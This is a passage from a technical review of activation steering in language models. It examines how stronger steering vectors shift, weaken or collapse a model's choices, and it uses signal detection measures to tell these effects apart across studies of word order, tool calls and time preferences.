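| 12 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 75% and 68% |
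| 60 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 55% and 55% |

If the two prompts are comparisons between options, ω·h corresponds to the unsteered utility gap. At low strengths D is near 1, so steering shifts the utilities but otherwise preserves the gaps between options. At intermediate strengths all the gaps shrink together, which looks exactly like growing choice noise. At very high strengths only b is left, so the model chooses at roughly even odds if b is near zero and gives the same answer 95 percent of the time if b is 3, whatever the options are. In a forced choice that answer could be the letter "A", which showing the options in both orders would reveal. Shifted utilities, added noise and a fixed answer would then be successive stages of one curve, and researchers could observe any of them depending on the steering strength they used.

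Successful steering would not rule out the later stages. Suppose that αm has reached 40 and D has fallen to 0.1. The two prompts then have log-odds of 4.2 and 3.8, or probabilities of 98.5 and 97.8 percent. Control would look almost perfect, even though the difference between the prompts had shrunk to a tenth of its original size. Gilg and colleagues report 99 percent, which could occur with this much decay or with none. Comparing two options that the vector affects equally would be more informative, because steering would then add nothing to the log-odds and any shrinkage would have to come from D.

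### Does decay come from leaving the learned region?

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the geometric assumption in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In layer 28, the average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop in the order of the week. They then replaced the activation with points on a path from one day's average to another's. When the path followed the loop, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. A straight path made probability jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day.

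Leaving the region of natural activations can therefore produce strange answers. But in this experiment they appeared in the middle of a straight path between two natural activations, whereas Xu and colleagues study a vector that carries the activation further and further away. The result also suggests that distance from the region matters more than the size of the vector, so a moderate vector that leaves the region could do more harm than a larger one that stays close to it.

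*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports two experiments, which steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical natural difference between a prompt that demonstrates the task and one that does not. Vectors of natural size had little effect. These results complicate the idea that small vectors are safe and large ones are not. If preference vectors behave the same way, steering may already take activations well outside their usual range at strengths where choices still respond in an orderly way. The flat region would then start where later layers can no longer process the activations properly, which could be far beyond that range.

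### If comparisons decay at different rates

Applying the formula to preferences also assumes that D is the same for every comparison. Xu and colleagues define D as an average over inputs, and the model may well break down at lower strengths on some inputs than on others. Bigelow and colleagues found that answers collapse at different strengths for different personas, and in Llama-3.1-8B the strength was highest for narcissism. But each persona had its own vector, so this does not show that a single vector makes answers to different questions collapse at different strengths.

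With a shared D, the ranking stays the same as long as D is above zero. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, and the model still chooses the option with the higher steered utility more than half the time, averaged over both orders. Cycle probability rises towards 0.25 because the choices get noisier, but no majority cycle appears.

Unequal decay makes the choices harder to interpret. Suppose that x almost always beats y and y almost always beats z, but steering has reduced the comparison between x and z to 50-50. The cycle probability is then about 0.5, well above the limit for a Thurstonian model. Weak transitivity barely holds, since x wins half of its comparisons with z. Because D is never negative, it can weaken a preference but not reverse it. Only a push that varies with the opponent, as in the earlier example with the table, would turn the ranking into a majority cycle. These experiments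 cannot rule out such a push, because they measured the odds of a concept rather than a full set of comparisons among the same options.

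## When strong steering makes the answer independent of the question

The decay formula has a constant that remains after the prompt has lost its influence, but Xu and colleagues assumed that constant rather than deriving it from how a transformer works. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives a similar end state, in which a large enough vector makes the model's next-token probabilities depend on the vector and no longer on the prompt.

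### How a few tokens take over

The derivation begins with a simplified language model. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept. Every prompt uses tokens from a single group, and a token is more likely after a prompt from its own group. The model stores one vector per prompt and multiplies it by a matrix to score the next token, with no layers in between. It reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly. The steering vector is the difference between the mean vector of prompts that express the target concept and the mean vector of prompts that do not.

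For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the prompts with the concept, minus its average after the prompts without it. Steering at strength m gives z the probability

p(z)·e^(m·M(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(m·M(z′)),

where p(z) is the unsteered probability for the current prompt and the sum runs over all tokens. M(z) is the same for every prompt.

Suppose that the unsteered model gives "A" a probability of 90 percent, "B" 9 percent and the word "joy" 1 percent, and that their values of M are 0, 1 and 2 respectively. As steering gets stronger, the probability of "B" rises to a peak of 32 percent at a strength of 2.25, then falls as "joy" rises to 94 percent at a strength of 5 and 99.7 percent at 8. If a different prompt swapped the unsteered probabilities of "A" and "B", "joy" would still have 97 percent at a strength of 8.

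The paper proves that in the simplified model, as steering gets stronger, every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except for tokens with the highest or lowest M. As steering strength grows without limit, the total probability of the tokens with the highest M approaches 1.

The example also shows how a forced choice can mislead. At a strength of 5, only 6 percent of replies name a letter. Of those, 94 percent name "B", which looks like a strong preference when the other replies are ignored.

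### What happens in a transformer

A transformer normalises the residual stream before each layer, which discards its length and keeps its direction. Once the added vector is much longer than the original activation, the result is almost the same for every prompt. Later layers cannot restore the difference, because their outputs stay limited in size however large the vector gets. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that, as the vector grows, the token scores converge to those the model's final step would compute from the steering vector alone. The proof does not establish how large the vector must be for a model to come close to this limit.

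These final scores are finite, unlike in the simplified model, so the log-odds between "A" and "B" also settle at a finite value. Like the constant in the decay formula, this value can lead the model to give the same answer nearly every time or to choose each answer about half the time.

The proof also assumes that the experimenter adds the vector at every position in the prompt, so it does not cover single-option steering. In that case, later layers would receive nearly the same signal from the steered tokens whatever the content of that option, but they could still receive information about the other option. The choice might then depend only on the unsteered option.

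To check the theory, the researchers steered 11 models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters towards 12 concepts. They tracked the probabilities of the tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200. As steering got stronger, most of these probabilities rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. Steering towards joy favoured words such as "ecstatic" and "happiness". The researchers also measured the steered models' error in predicting a million tokens of ordinary web text. The error levelled off at large strengths, as it should if the predictions no longer depend on the text. This is indirect evidence, since a direct test would compare the steered probabilities across many prompts.

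The simplified model was less successful at identifying which tokens dominate. At intermediate layers, where experimenters usually steer, the dominant tokens were generally not the ones with the highest M, and the most likely token was sometimes a punctuation mark.

In the simplified model, when the steering strength is near zero, the log-odds between two tokens change in proportion to the strength, while the prediction error grows with its square. Halving a small strength therefore halves the shift in log-odds but cuts the increase in error to a quarter.

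### A fixed letter or a coin flip

In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) observed a fixed answer in a forced choice. The models played 144 two-player games by choosing "Option J" or "Option P". The researchers presented each game in four versions so that neither letter always stood for the same action.

At large strengths, steering reversed 78 to 99 percent of the choices, compared with 10 to 30 percent for a random vector of the same length. But wherever the vector had a large effect, adding it produced "J" and subtracting it produced "P", whichever actions the letters stood for. Averaged over the four versions, the effect on the chosen action was about zero. Ferraz and colleagues call this a "fake null", because the vector seems to do nothing on average even though it almost completely controlled the letter.

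They then used smaller strengths and removed the component of the vector that directly favours a letter. At layer 65, the revised vector moved both Qwen models towards the better action in all nine games where one action is best for each player whatever the other does. At layer 79, removing the letter component eliminated nearly all of the steering effect. A vector can therefore contain a letter preference alongside the concept it is supposed to represent. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes a related problem, in which some vectors built from multiple-choice questions steer better when the intended answer is "A" and others when it is "B".

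Moderate steering does not always produce a fixed answer. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a control experiment that ran 750 steered trials on each of several questions that Qwen and Llama normally answer with "no". Qwen answered "yes" noticeably more often on only one of its questions, where the rate rose to 22.7 percent. These trials used steering strengths within each model's effective range, so they do not show what happens above it.

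A collapse to random answers is harder to identify, because its usual sign can also appear when the model always gives the same answer. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 philosophy questions. In each prompt, the user states an opinion, and one of the two answers agrees with it. They flag a steering condition as degraded when the model agrees with the user about 50 percent of the time and the average log-odds of agreeing approach those under random vectors.

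They show every question in both orders because Gemma has a 93 percent bias towards option A. Averaging over the two orders makes a model that always answers "A" look like one that answers at random, in both the log-odds and the rate of agreement. The flag can therefore detect that something has gone wrong, but not whether the model is always answering "A" or answering at random.

On Gemma, agreeing with the user 50 percent of the time can also be a sign of success. The unsteered model agrees 59.7 percent of the time, and a vector for the role of a skeptic lowers this by 9.6 points, to about 50 percent. Under the researchers' rule, this result differs from a collapse because the log-odds of agreeing fall by 0.71 with the skeptic vector but by an average of only 0.15 with random vectors of the same length, so the vector's direction clearly matters. Even so, a model that ignored only the user's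 opinion and a model that ignored the whole question would both agree half the time.

A steered model may also stop giving either answer. With a "pacifist" vector at a strength of 500, Qwen produced repetitive loops in response to all 16 factual claims that Kelkar and colleagues tried. The forced-choice measure would not reveal this because it compares the scores of the two answer letters without measuring how likely the model is to write either one. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) addresses this by also recording the total probability of "A" and "B" in both orders. In the example with "joy", that total would have fallen from 99 to 6 percent.

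### Three responses to stronger steering

Models approach collapse in different ways. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits and used them to steer Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. The model worked through 50 scenarios in which it could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Yap counted the model's tool calls, including requests to the user.

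Without steering, the model made an average of 0.30 calls per scenario, not counting calls to ask the user, and made no calls of any kind in 38 percent of scenarios. The table gives both figures for three of the vectors, added at every token.

| Vector | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.88 (22%) | 2.10 (30%) | 1.92 (36%) | 0 (100%) |
| Tool use | 0.72 (52%) | 1.48 (58%) | 4.00 (26%) | – |
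| Deference | 0.44 (58%) | 1.22 (46%) | 0 (100%) | – |

The autonomy and deference vectors show a rise and then a sudden drop, after which the model makes no calls. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found that most personality traits become more visible and then less visible as steering gets stronger. In that study, however, the coherence of the text fell steadily rather than staying stable and then dropping suddenly.

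The tool-use vector instead made the model switch abruptly to a new behaviour. The share of scenarios with no tool calls rose from 38 to 58 percent at a strength of 2, but at 3 the model called tools more than at any lower strength. That reversal is too large to be chance, although the earlier rise is only borderline significant with 50 scenarios. The new behaviour may be close to a fixed answer, since 88 percent of the calls were web searches. Yap's totals do not show whether those searches suited the scenarios.

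Yap found that, with the vectors for persistence and risk calibration, the model asked the user for help less often as steering strength increased, but did not reliably do anything else instead.

Yap concludes that a vector's direction matters as well as its size. At a strength of 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the root-mean-square norm of the residual stream, and the model still made tool calls in 74 percent of scenarios. The deference vector was only 10.2 times that norm, and the model stopped making tool calls. But Yap added the two vectors at different layers, which could explain the difference. Tool calls are also a rough measure of coherence, because the unsteered model made them in only 62 percent of scenarios.

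The risk-calibration vector is a better comparison because it acts at the same layer as the tool-use vector and is almost as long (22.5 against 23.8), and the probes behind the two vectors predict their traits about equally well. Yet only the tool-use vector led the model to act more. So a strength that is safe for one preference vector may be too high for another, even at the same layer of the same model.

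### Why a safe strength does not carry over between models

Part of the difference between models comes from the scale of their activations. Kelkar and colleagues tried strengths up to 5,000 on Gemma but only 500 on Qwen, whose activations are smaller at the steered layer. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) steers with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler components. These features are about 160 times larger in Gemma-3-1B than in GPT-2 or Pythia. Adjusting the strength for their size recovered 93 to 99 percent of the best effect found by searching.

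*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* goes further and treats a given fraction of the activation norm as having the same meaning in every model. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, provides evidence against this. Liu steered with single neurons, each of which writes to the residual stream along its own fixed vector v. If r is the residual stream and t is the dose, Liu's unit is

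g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖,

the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation. At g = 1 the two are equally long. Since they are usually almost perpendicular, the sum then points 45 degrees away from the original activation.

Liu increased the steering strength for 24 randomly chosen neurons per model until the text became highly repetitive. The last column of the table gives the participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions that account for most of the activation's length.

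| Model | Average g at collapse | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 25.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 184 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 1.1 |

Qwen and Llama collapse at a steering strength of around 1.5, when the activation has turned by about 56 degrees. Gemma collapses at 0.31, after a turn of only 17 degrees. According to Liu, this is because almost all of the length of Gemma's activations lies along a single dimension, while the information the model computes with lies in the others. A steering vector can therefore be short compared with the whole activation but long compared with the part that carries this information.

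A rough calculation supports this. On the usual definition, a participation ratio of 1.1 means that one dimension holds about 95 percent of the squared length. The other dimensions together have about 0.22 of the total length, so a vector with 0.31 of the total length is about 1.4 times as long as that remainder. That ratio is close to the collapse point of the other models. However, Gemma is the only fragile model among the eight, and the overall correlation between participation ratio and collapse point is not statistically significant.

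Liu did not test Gemma-3-27B, but if it has the same structure, this would help explain why Gilg and colleagues could control its choices with a vector only 0.06 times the average activation norm, and why nearly all outputs failed at 0.10 when they steered every token. The same fractions might have little effect on Qwen or Llama. A strength of 0.5 would be well below the collapse point for those two models but above it for Gemma-3-4B.

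The choice of unit can change which model appears most fragile. Mistral 7B has the highest collapse point in Liu's table, but it has the narrowest usable range in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), which states strength as a raw coefficient. In that study, Mistral fails to produce usable text at −6, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini produce usable text at every strength tested. The two studies also used different vectors, which may explain part of the difference.

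Liu's averages are not safe limits for preference experiments. Collapse points vary between neurons in the same model, and a one-letter answer is too short to show repetition, so a model's answers could stop depending on the options well before its longer text becomes repetitive.

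## Two tests that separate a shifted choice from a weakened one

Steering can change a model's answers in two ways before they stop depending on the question. It can shift them all towards one answer, or weaken them by moving every probability towards 50 percent. Suppose the log-odds of answering "yes" to three questions are 2, 1 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of 88, 73 and 27 percent. If steering adds 1 to each of the log-odds, the probabilities become 95, 88 and 50 percent. If it halves the original log-odds, they become 73, 62 and 38 percent. The decay formula of Xu and colleagues contains both changes, because the steering term shifts the log-odds and the factor D shrinks them. Two experiments from 2026 test shifting and weakening separately, one with word order and the other with decisions about when to act.

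### Word order in eight languages

English speakers usually say "men and women", although "women and men" is also grammatical. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, studied 75 such pairs of concepts in each of eight languages. They counted how often each order occurs in large collections of web text. They then calculated the log-probability s that a language model assigns to each order after an opening such as "People always say:". The model's preference is

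P(A before B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_AB − s_BA)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the log-probability of each order in place of its utility. The model doesn't choose a letter and its replies aren't sampled, so neither a bias toward certain letters nor sampling noise affects the result.

The steering experiment used Qwen3-4B, which prefers the more common order about three-quarters of the time, but its probabilities differ from those in the web text by 23 percentage points on average. To find a steering direction, Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on the layer-14 activation at the last token of each phrase. The probes predicted how firm the convention is, whichever order it favours. This was measured as |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of the web text that uses one of the two orders. On phrases left out of training, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the true values.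 Each probe used only about 12 of the 2,560 numbers in the activation. They averaged the weights of five probes, scaled the result to a length of 1, and added it at every token with strengths of ±10, ±20 and ±50.

They then sorted the word orders by their unsteered probability and plotted the steered probabilities in the same sequence. The unsteered curve is S-shaped, running from orders the model almost never favours to orders it strongly favours. Large positive steering strengths flattened the curve by raising the low probabilities and lowering the high ones, most clearly in Indonesian and Russian and more mildly in English. If the plot includes both orders of each phrase, the rise and the fall are the same finding, because the two orders' probabilities add up to 1.

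The Japanese and Chinese curves changed little, since many of their probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. Halving the log-odds takes a probability of 80 percent down to 67 percent, but takes 99.9 percent down only to 97 percent. The vector could therefore have weakened the log-odds by the same proportion in all eight languages, with almost no visible change in these two. A plot of log-odds would show whether it did.

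Yang and colleagues conclude that steering mainly changes how strongly the model favours the order it already prefers. For example, steering made "men and women" less likely in languages where the model favoured that order, but more likely in Turkish, where it favoured the reverse. A push towards one fixed order would have changed the phrase's likelihood in the same direction in all these languages. In terms of utilities, the gap between the two orders shrank, which looks the same in a fit as an increase in noise.

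### Is it a dial for preference strength?

It is less clear that the vector controls the strength of a preference. The probes predict strength, so adding the vector should strengthen preferences and subtracting it should weaken them. But the curves flattened most when the researchers added a large multiple of the vector, and the preference in the "men and women" example weakened when they subtracted it. Weakening in both directions looks more like the decay that Xu and colleagues describe, where D falls as the activation moves away from its normal region on either side. Yang and colleagues report no test with a random vector of the same length, so any sufficiently large vector might have flattened the curves.

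A flatter curve also doesn't show that every preference weakened by the same proportion. Suppose the usual order has a probability of 90 percent, or log-odds of 2.2, for every phrase in a group. Halving the log-odds gives 75 percent for every phrase. If steering instead adds 2.2 to half the phrases and subtracts 2.2 from the others, their probabilities become 99 and 50 percent, which average 74 percent. The average curve is almost the same in both cases, but in the second case the model no longer prefers either order for half the phrases and prefers the usual order more strongly for the rest. The researchers would have to compare each phrase's log-odds before and after steering to tell the two cases apart.

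Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, made such a comparison and found that steering did not preserve the order of the items. "Some" often suggests "not all", while other words, such as "warm", suggest "not hot" less strongly. Cho added one vector with a fixed strength to the activations for sentences containing such words. The activations moved towards the "not all" type of reading in all four models, but the order of the items by how far they leaned towards this reading before steering had almost no correlation with their order afterwards (rank correlations between −0.02 and 0.05). This is limited evidence about choices because Cho compared activations with one another instead of measuring the models' answers. Such readings were also rare before steering, so there may have been little variation to preserve.

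### Sensitivity and criterion

When each question has a right answer, signal detection theory offers a way to separate a shift from a loss of information. Psychologists developed it to study perception. Let H be the rate at which a model says yes when yes is right, and F the rate at which it says yes when yes is wrong. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The two measures are

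d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

The theory assumes that each question gives the model evidence for yes, drawn from one bell curve if yes is right and from another if it is wrong. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves' means in standard deviations. The model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold, and the criterion, c, is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the means. A positive c means the model is biased toward saying no.

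Suppose H is 0.80 and F is 0.30. Then z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −0.52, so d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16. Raising the criterion by 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from both z values, while halving the sensitivity moves them closer together. The last two columns assume that each answer is correct for the same number of questions.

| | H | F | Share of "yes" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.30 | 55% | 75% |
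| Criterion raised by 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 39% | 74% |
| Sensitivity halved | 0.69 | 0.43 | 56% | 63% |

Both changes lower H by a similar amount, so an experimenter who looked only at questions where yes is right could easily confuse them. False alarms distinguish them, because F falls with one change and rises with the other.

Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that a change of criterion also cannot reverse the order of the evidence. Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and some models gave "AI" a higher score for the human texts than for the AI texts. This makes d′ negative, which a general bias towards "human" or "AI" cannot do. When the prompt changed the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 percent, the criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons while sensitivity stayed roughly the same, so an ordinary prompt can produce something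 close to a pure shift.

### Steering the decision to act

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can produce such a shift in 16 open-weight models. They wrote 1,880 yes-or-no questions about tools, such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room, and whether it is for a dangerously wet one. For each model, they trained a probe to predict the model's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct, from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They took this activation 60 percent of the way through the layers and steered the model by adding the probe's direction there.

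They measured the effect on 600 examples from When2Call, a benchmark that tests when a model should call a tool. Half of the examples need a tool. The model can call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it cannot answer, or answer directly. Calling a tool counts as "yes", so H is the rate of calls when a tool is needed and F is the rate when it isn't.

The length of the added vector is λ/√n times the average activation norm, where λ is the stated strength and n is the number of values in an activation. If n is 4,096, a strength of 16 adds a vector a quarter as long as the average activation, and a strength of 64 adds one of equal length. Dong and colleagues ran each model at a range of positive and negative strengths. They kept only the strengths at which d′ stayed within 25 percent of its unsteered value, and from these chose the strength with the lowest c. The chosen strengths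 ranged from −32 to 96. For one model, no strength met the condition.

A shift towards calling tools had to pass four tests:

- It was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.
- It was at least three times as large as the largest shift from three control vectors of the same length, two random and one perpendicular to the probe's direction.
- At least half of it remained after the researchers removed any overlap with directions for refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and general engagement.
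- The criterion moved steadily in one direction as strength increased.

Eleven of the 16 models passed the first test, but only four passed every test. The table gives the change in c across all the strengths that kept d′ within the limit.

| Model | Chosen strength | Change in c | Multiple of largest control shift | Share left after removing other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 32 | −1.04 | 4.8 | 101% |
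| Mistral-Small-24B | 64 | −1.14 | 4.9 | 109% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | −0.27 | 3.7 | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64 | −0.65 | 3.4 | 69% |

Of the other seven models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B met the numerical thresholds in the first three tests, so they must have failed because their criterion did not move steadily with steering strength. In the remaining five, the shift was less than twice the largest shift produced by any control vector.

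One of those five is Gemma-3-27B, whose choices between tasks Gilg and colleagues controlled almost completely, but its criterion hardly moved here. Depth may be part of the reason. The vector here was at about layer 37, 60 percent of the way through the model's 62 layers, while Gilg and colleagues' preference vector worked well only between layers 17 and 26. The two vectors also came from different data and acted on different tokens.

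At the steering strength chosen for it, Mistral-Small-24B called a tool in 55 percent of cases, up from 37 percent, and the criterion c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Its accuracy fell by 3 points. Correct calls and false alarms both increased, as expected when the criterion shifts.

### How much sensitivity survives

The selection rule guarantees that d′ stays within 25 percent of its original value at the chosen strengths, so this figure is not a finding. The limit is also fairly loose. In the example above, losing a quarter of d′ with no change in c would turn rates of 0.80 and 0.30 into 0.75 and 0.36.

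A test on held-out questions gives better evidence. Dong and colleagues split their own questions about tools into two halves. They used one half to find the direction and to choose the strength that gave the best accuracy on that half. On the other half, c fell from 0.75 to 0.42 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.57 to 0.39 in Qwen3.5-27B, while sensitivity changed by only −0.02 and +0.03. Choosing by accuracy also avoids strengths that do obvious damage, so the result shows that choices can shift with little loss of sensitivity, but not that they do so at every strength.

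They also checked whether the When2Call results depended on using the same examples to choose the steering strength and to evaluate it. For each of five models, they repeatedly chose the strength on a random half of the examples and measured the shift on the other half. In four models, the shift was nearly the same as before. For Mistral-Small-24B, the median change in c was −0.53, the same as on the full set. The fifth model, phi-4, had no reliable shift.

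But the result doesn't always carry over to other tasks. Mistral-Small-24B passed every test on When2Call, yet on two of four further benchmarks its sensitivity was outside the 25 percent limit at every strength.

In a second check, Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, so that the shift became part of their weights and they no longer needed the vector. They calculated the AUC, the chance that a question where acting is right gets a higher score for acting than a question where it is wrong. The AUC doesn't depend on the model's threshold. Across five other benchmarks, it changed by at most 0.012, while c moved towards acting every time. The researchers had not used these benchmarks to choose the strengths, so this is stronger evidence that a shift can leave the model's ranking of questions intact. However, the result applies to the retrained models,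 not to activation steering itself.

Random vectors did not have the same effect. Dong and colleagues scaled two random vectors for each of these four models until each changed the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores as much as the real vector did. Four of the eight random vectors left the criterion roughly where it was, and the other four made the model give the same answer to nearly every question. Whether a change of a given size produces a graded shift or a fixed answer can therefore depend on the vector's direction.

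### When d′ is misleading

The formula for d′ assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, moving the threshold changes d′ even when the evidence stays the same. In Qwen3-8B, the trained-in shift raised d′ by 0.72 on a benchmark about missing information, but the AUC fell slightly. The apparent gain in sensitivity came from a large change in the criterion.

The same problem can make steering appear to have damaged a model. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, a vector for fear made a model that inspects photographs of earthquake damage much readier to call a building unsafe. It flagged 76 percent of the unsafe buildings instead of 27 percent, c fell by 1.52, and d′ fell by a third, from 1.52 to 1.03. The fall in d′ is weak evidence that the vector made the model worse at recognising unsafe buildings. When *FearCaut-Qwen* instead lowered the threshold on the unsteered model's probabilities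 until it flagged the same number of buildings, d′ fell further, to 0.53, although the evidence had not changed. The unsteered model's original d′ also depended on a small correction to the rates, because it had no false alarms among 28 buildings and z(0) is infinite.

The AUC is also less reliable when the model writes the answers that the experimenter scores. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing the temperature works like changing the criterion in three models answering factual questions. A higher temperature moved the criterion, but it also raised the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest settings, even though the models had learned nothing and their accuracy fell. It changed which answers the models wrote and how far apart the scores of right and wrong answers were. Comparing a steered and an unsteered model is safer when both score the same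 fixed options.

### A shift towards acting or towards "Yes"

A criterion can move because a model becomes more inclined to act or because it becomes more inclined to say "Yes". Dong and colleagues separated the two in their retrained models by reversing the question, for example asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model more inclined to act should then answer "No" more often. Gemma-3-12B acted 9 percentage points more often with the original wording and 11 points less often with the reversed wordings, so nearly all of its shift was towards the word "Yes". Qwen3-8B acted 30 points more often with the original wording and 11 points less often with the reversed wordings, so some of its shift was towards acting.

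The answers on When2Call do not include "Yes", so a preference for that word can't directly explain the shift there. Dong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a copy whose only change was a higher score for "Yes". The trained model's criterion on When2Call moved about half as far as it did when the model was trained on a steered copy. Learning to say "Yes" more often had apparently made the model somewhat more likely to call tools.

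*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) measures the contribution of the answer words more directly. It takes a direction from Yes/No judgments of whether an answer is correct, then applies it when the model must answer with other labels. One unit of strength moved the log-odds of a "correct" verdict by 2.39 with "Yes" and "No", by 1.30 when "A" meant correct, and by 0.46 when "B" did. Averaging the two letter results cancels out a preference for either letter and leaves 0.88, about 37 percent of the original effect.

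For many purposes, adding a constant to the score of one answer word works as well as steering. Dong and colleagues compared the two methods on five models and four benchmarks, using 50 labelled examples to choose the size and direction of each. The constant did at least as well in 19 of 20 cases. We would expect this result if steering only added the same amount to the log-odds for every question, as in Bigelow and colleagues' account.

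### Each test misses what the other detects

The word-order experiment found that steering weakened choices, while the tool experiment found that it shifted them with little loss of sensitivity. These results would be compatible even if both experiments had used the same model and vector, because the two tests respond to different changes.

On When2Call, Dong and colleagues always took the model's most likely reply. If steering halved all the log-odds, the most likely reply to every question would stay the same, and so would H, F, d′ and c. The AUC would not change either, because halving keeps the questions in the same order. These measures would therefore not detect the proportional weakening that Yang and colleagues describe. If replies were sampled at temperature 1 instead, the weakening would bring H and F closer together and lower d′.

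The curves in the word-order experiment respond to weakening, but they cannot show whether each phrase kept its place relative to the others. The AUC is designed to detect that kind of disorder. A single vector could therefore flatten the curve without changing the AUC.

Dong and colleagues describe a measure that could detect both a shift and proportional weakening. They take two questions about the same tool, such as a hotplate for very cold food and a hotplate for very hot food. For each question, they subtract the score for "No" from the score for "Yes". If the differences are 3 and −1, their sum is 2 and the gap between them is 4. A shift of 1 towards "Yes" makes them 4 and 0, so the sum rises to 4 and the gap stays at 4. Halving the original differences gives 1.5 and −0.5, which cuts the gap to 2. By tracking the sum and the gap as steering gets stronger, an experimenter could see when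 a shift turns into weakening.

### Applying the tests to preferences

Preferences have no right answer, so signal detection needs another standard, which could be the unsteered model's utilities. H would then be the rate of answering "A" when Option A has the higher unsteered utility, and F the rate of answering "A" when Option B does. The criterion would measure the preference for a letter, and d′ would measure how closely the choices follow the old utilities. The criterion would also distinguish a fixed answer from random replies. Both give a d′ of zero, but the criterion is far below zero if the model always answers "A" and zero if it answers at random.

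However, a clean change in utilities would also lower this d′. In the earlier example with the story, the equation and the table, each with a variance of 1, pooling the three pairs gives a d′ of 1.78 before steering. Raising the table's utility by 1.5 reduces d′ to 0.44, because the table now usually beats the equation and the old utilities predict the opposite. Doubling the noise reduces it to 0.93. The clean change therefore looks like a greater loss of sensitivity than the added noise does, even though a single ranking still fits the choices after the change.

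The experimenter can correct for this by fitting new utilities to some of the steered replies and using them to score the rest. Under the new utilities, d′ is 0.93 in both cases. The choices follow the new utilities much better than the old ones after the clean move, but follow both equally well after the noise doubles. Reporting d′ for both the old and new utilities would therefore show how much of a change was movement and how much was weakening.

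Neither experiment tests transitivity. A phrase with two possible orders gives only one comparison, and a decision about whether to use a tool concerns one action at a time, so neither could have revealed a cycle. High sensitivity would not rule out a cycle. Steering can create one when its push on an option depends on the alternative, as in the earlier example with the table. A cycle among three closely ranked options would barely affect d′ or the AUC if there were hundreds of other options with much larger gaps. Only comparisons among those three would reveal it.

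## Steering time preferences in Qwen3

Choices between money now and money later can test coherence without right answers or fitted utilities. Whether someone prefers $100 now or $150 in a year, raising the $150 to $200 or shortening the year to a month should never make waiting less attractive. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, varied both the amount and the delay while steering Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

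### Money now or more money later

Mráz and Shenk built their vector from 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. For one question about planning a project, the short-term answer covers what a team can deliver in 30 days, and the long-term answer covers where it wants to be in 10 years. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, then took the difference between the means for long-term and short-term answers. They did this at every fourth layer from 24 to 48, out of 64. Mráz and Shenk caution that the vector may represent more than time, because the long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive.

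They scaled each vector to a length of 1, so a strength of 128 adds a vector of length 128. In the money experiment, this length was always less than 70 percent of the residual stream's average norm. They steered one layer at a time, adding the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the reply. Positive strengths push the model towards the long term. The vector is added in the same way in every comparison, unlike in the main runs on Gemma.

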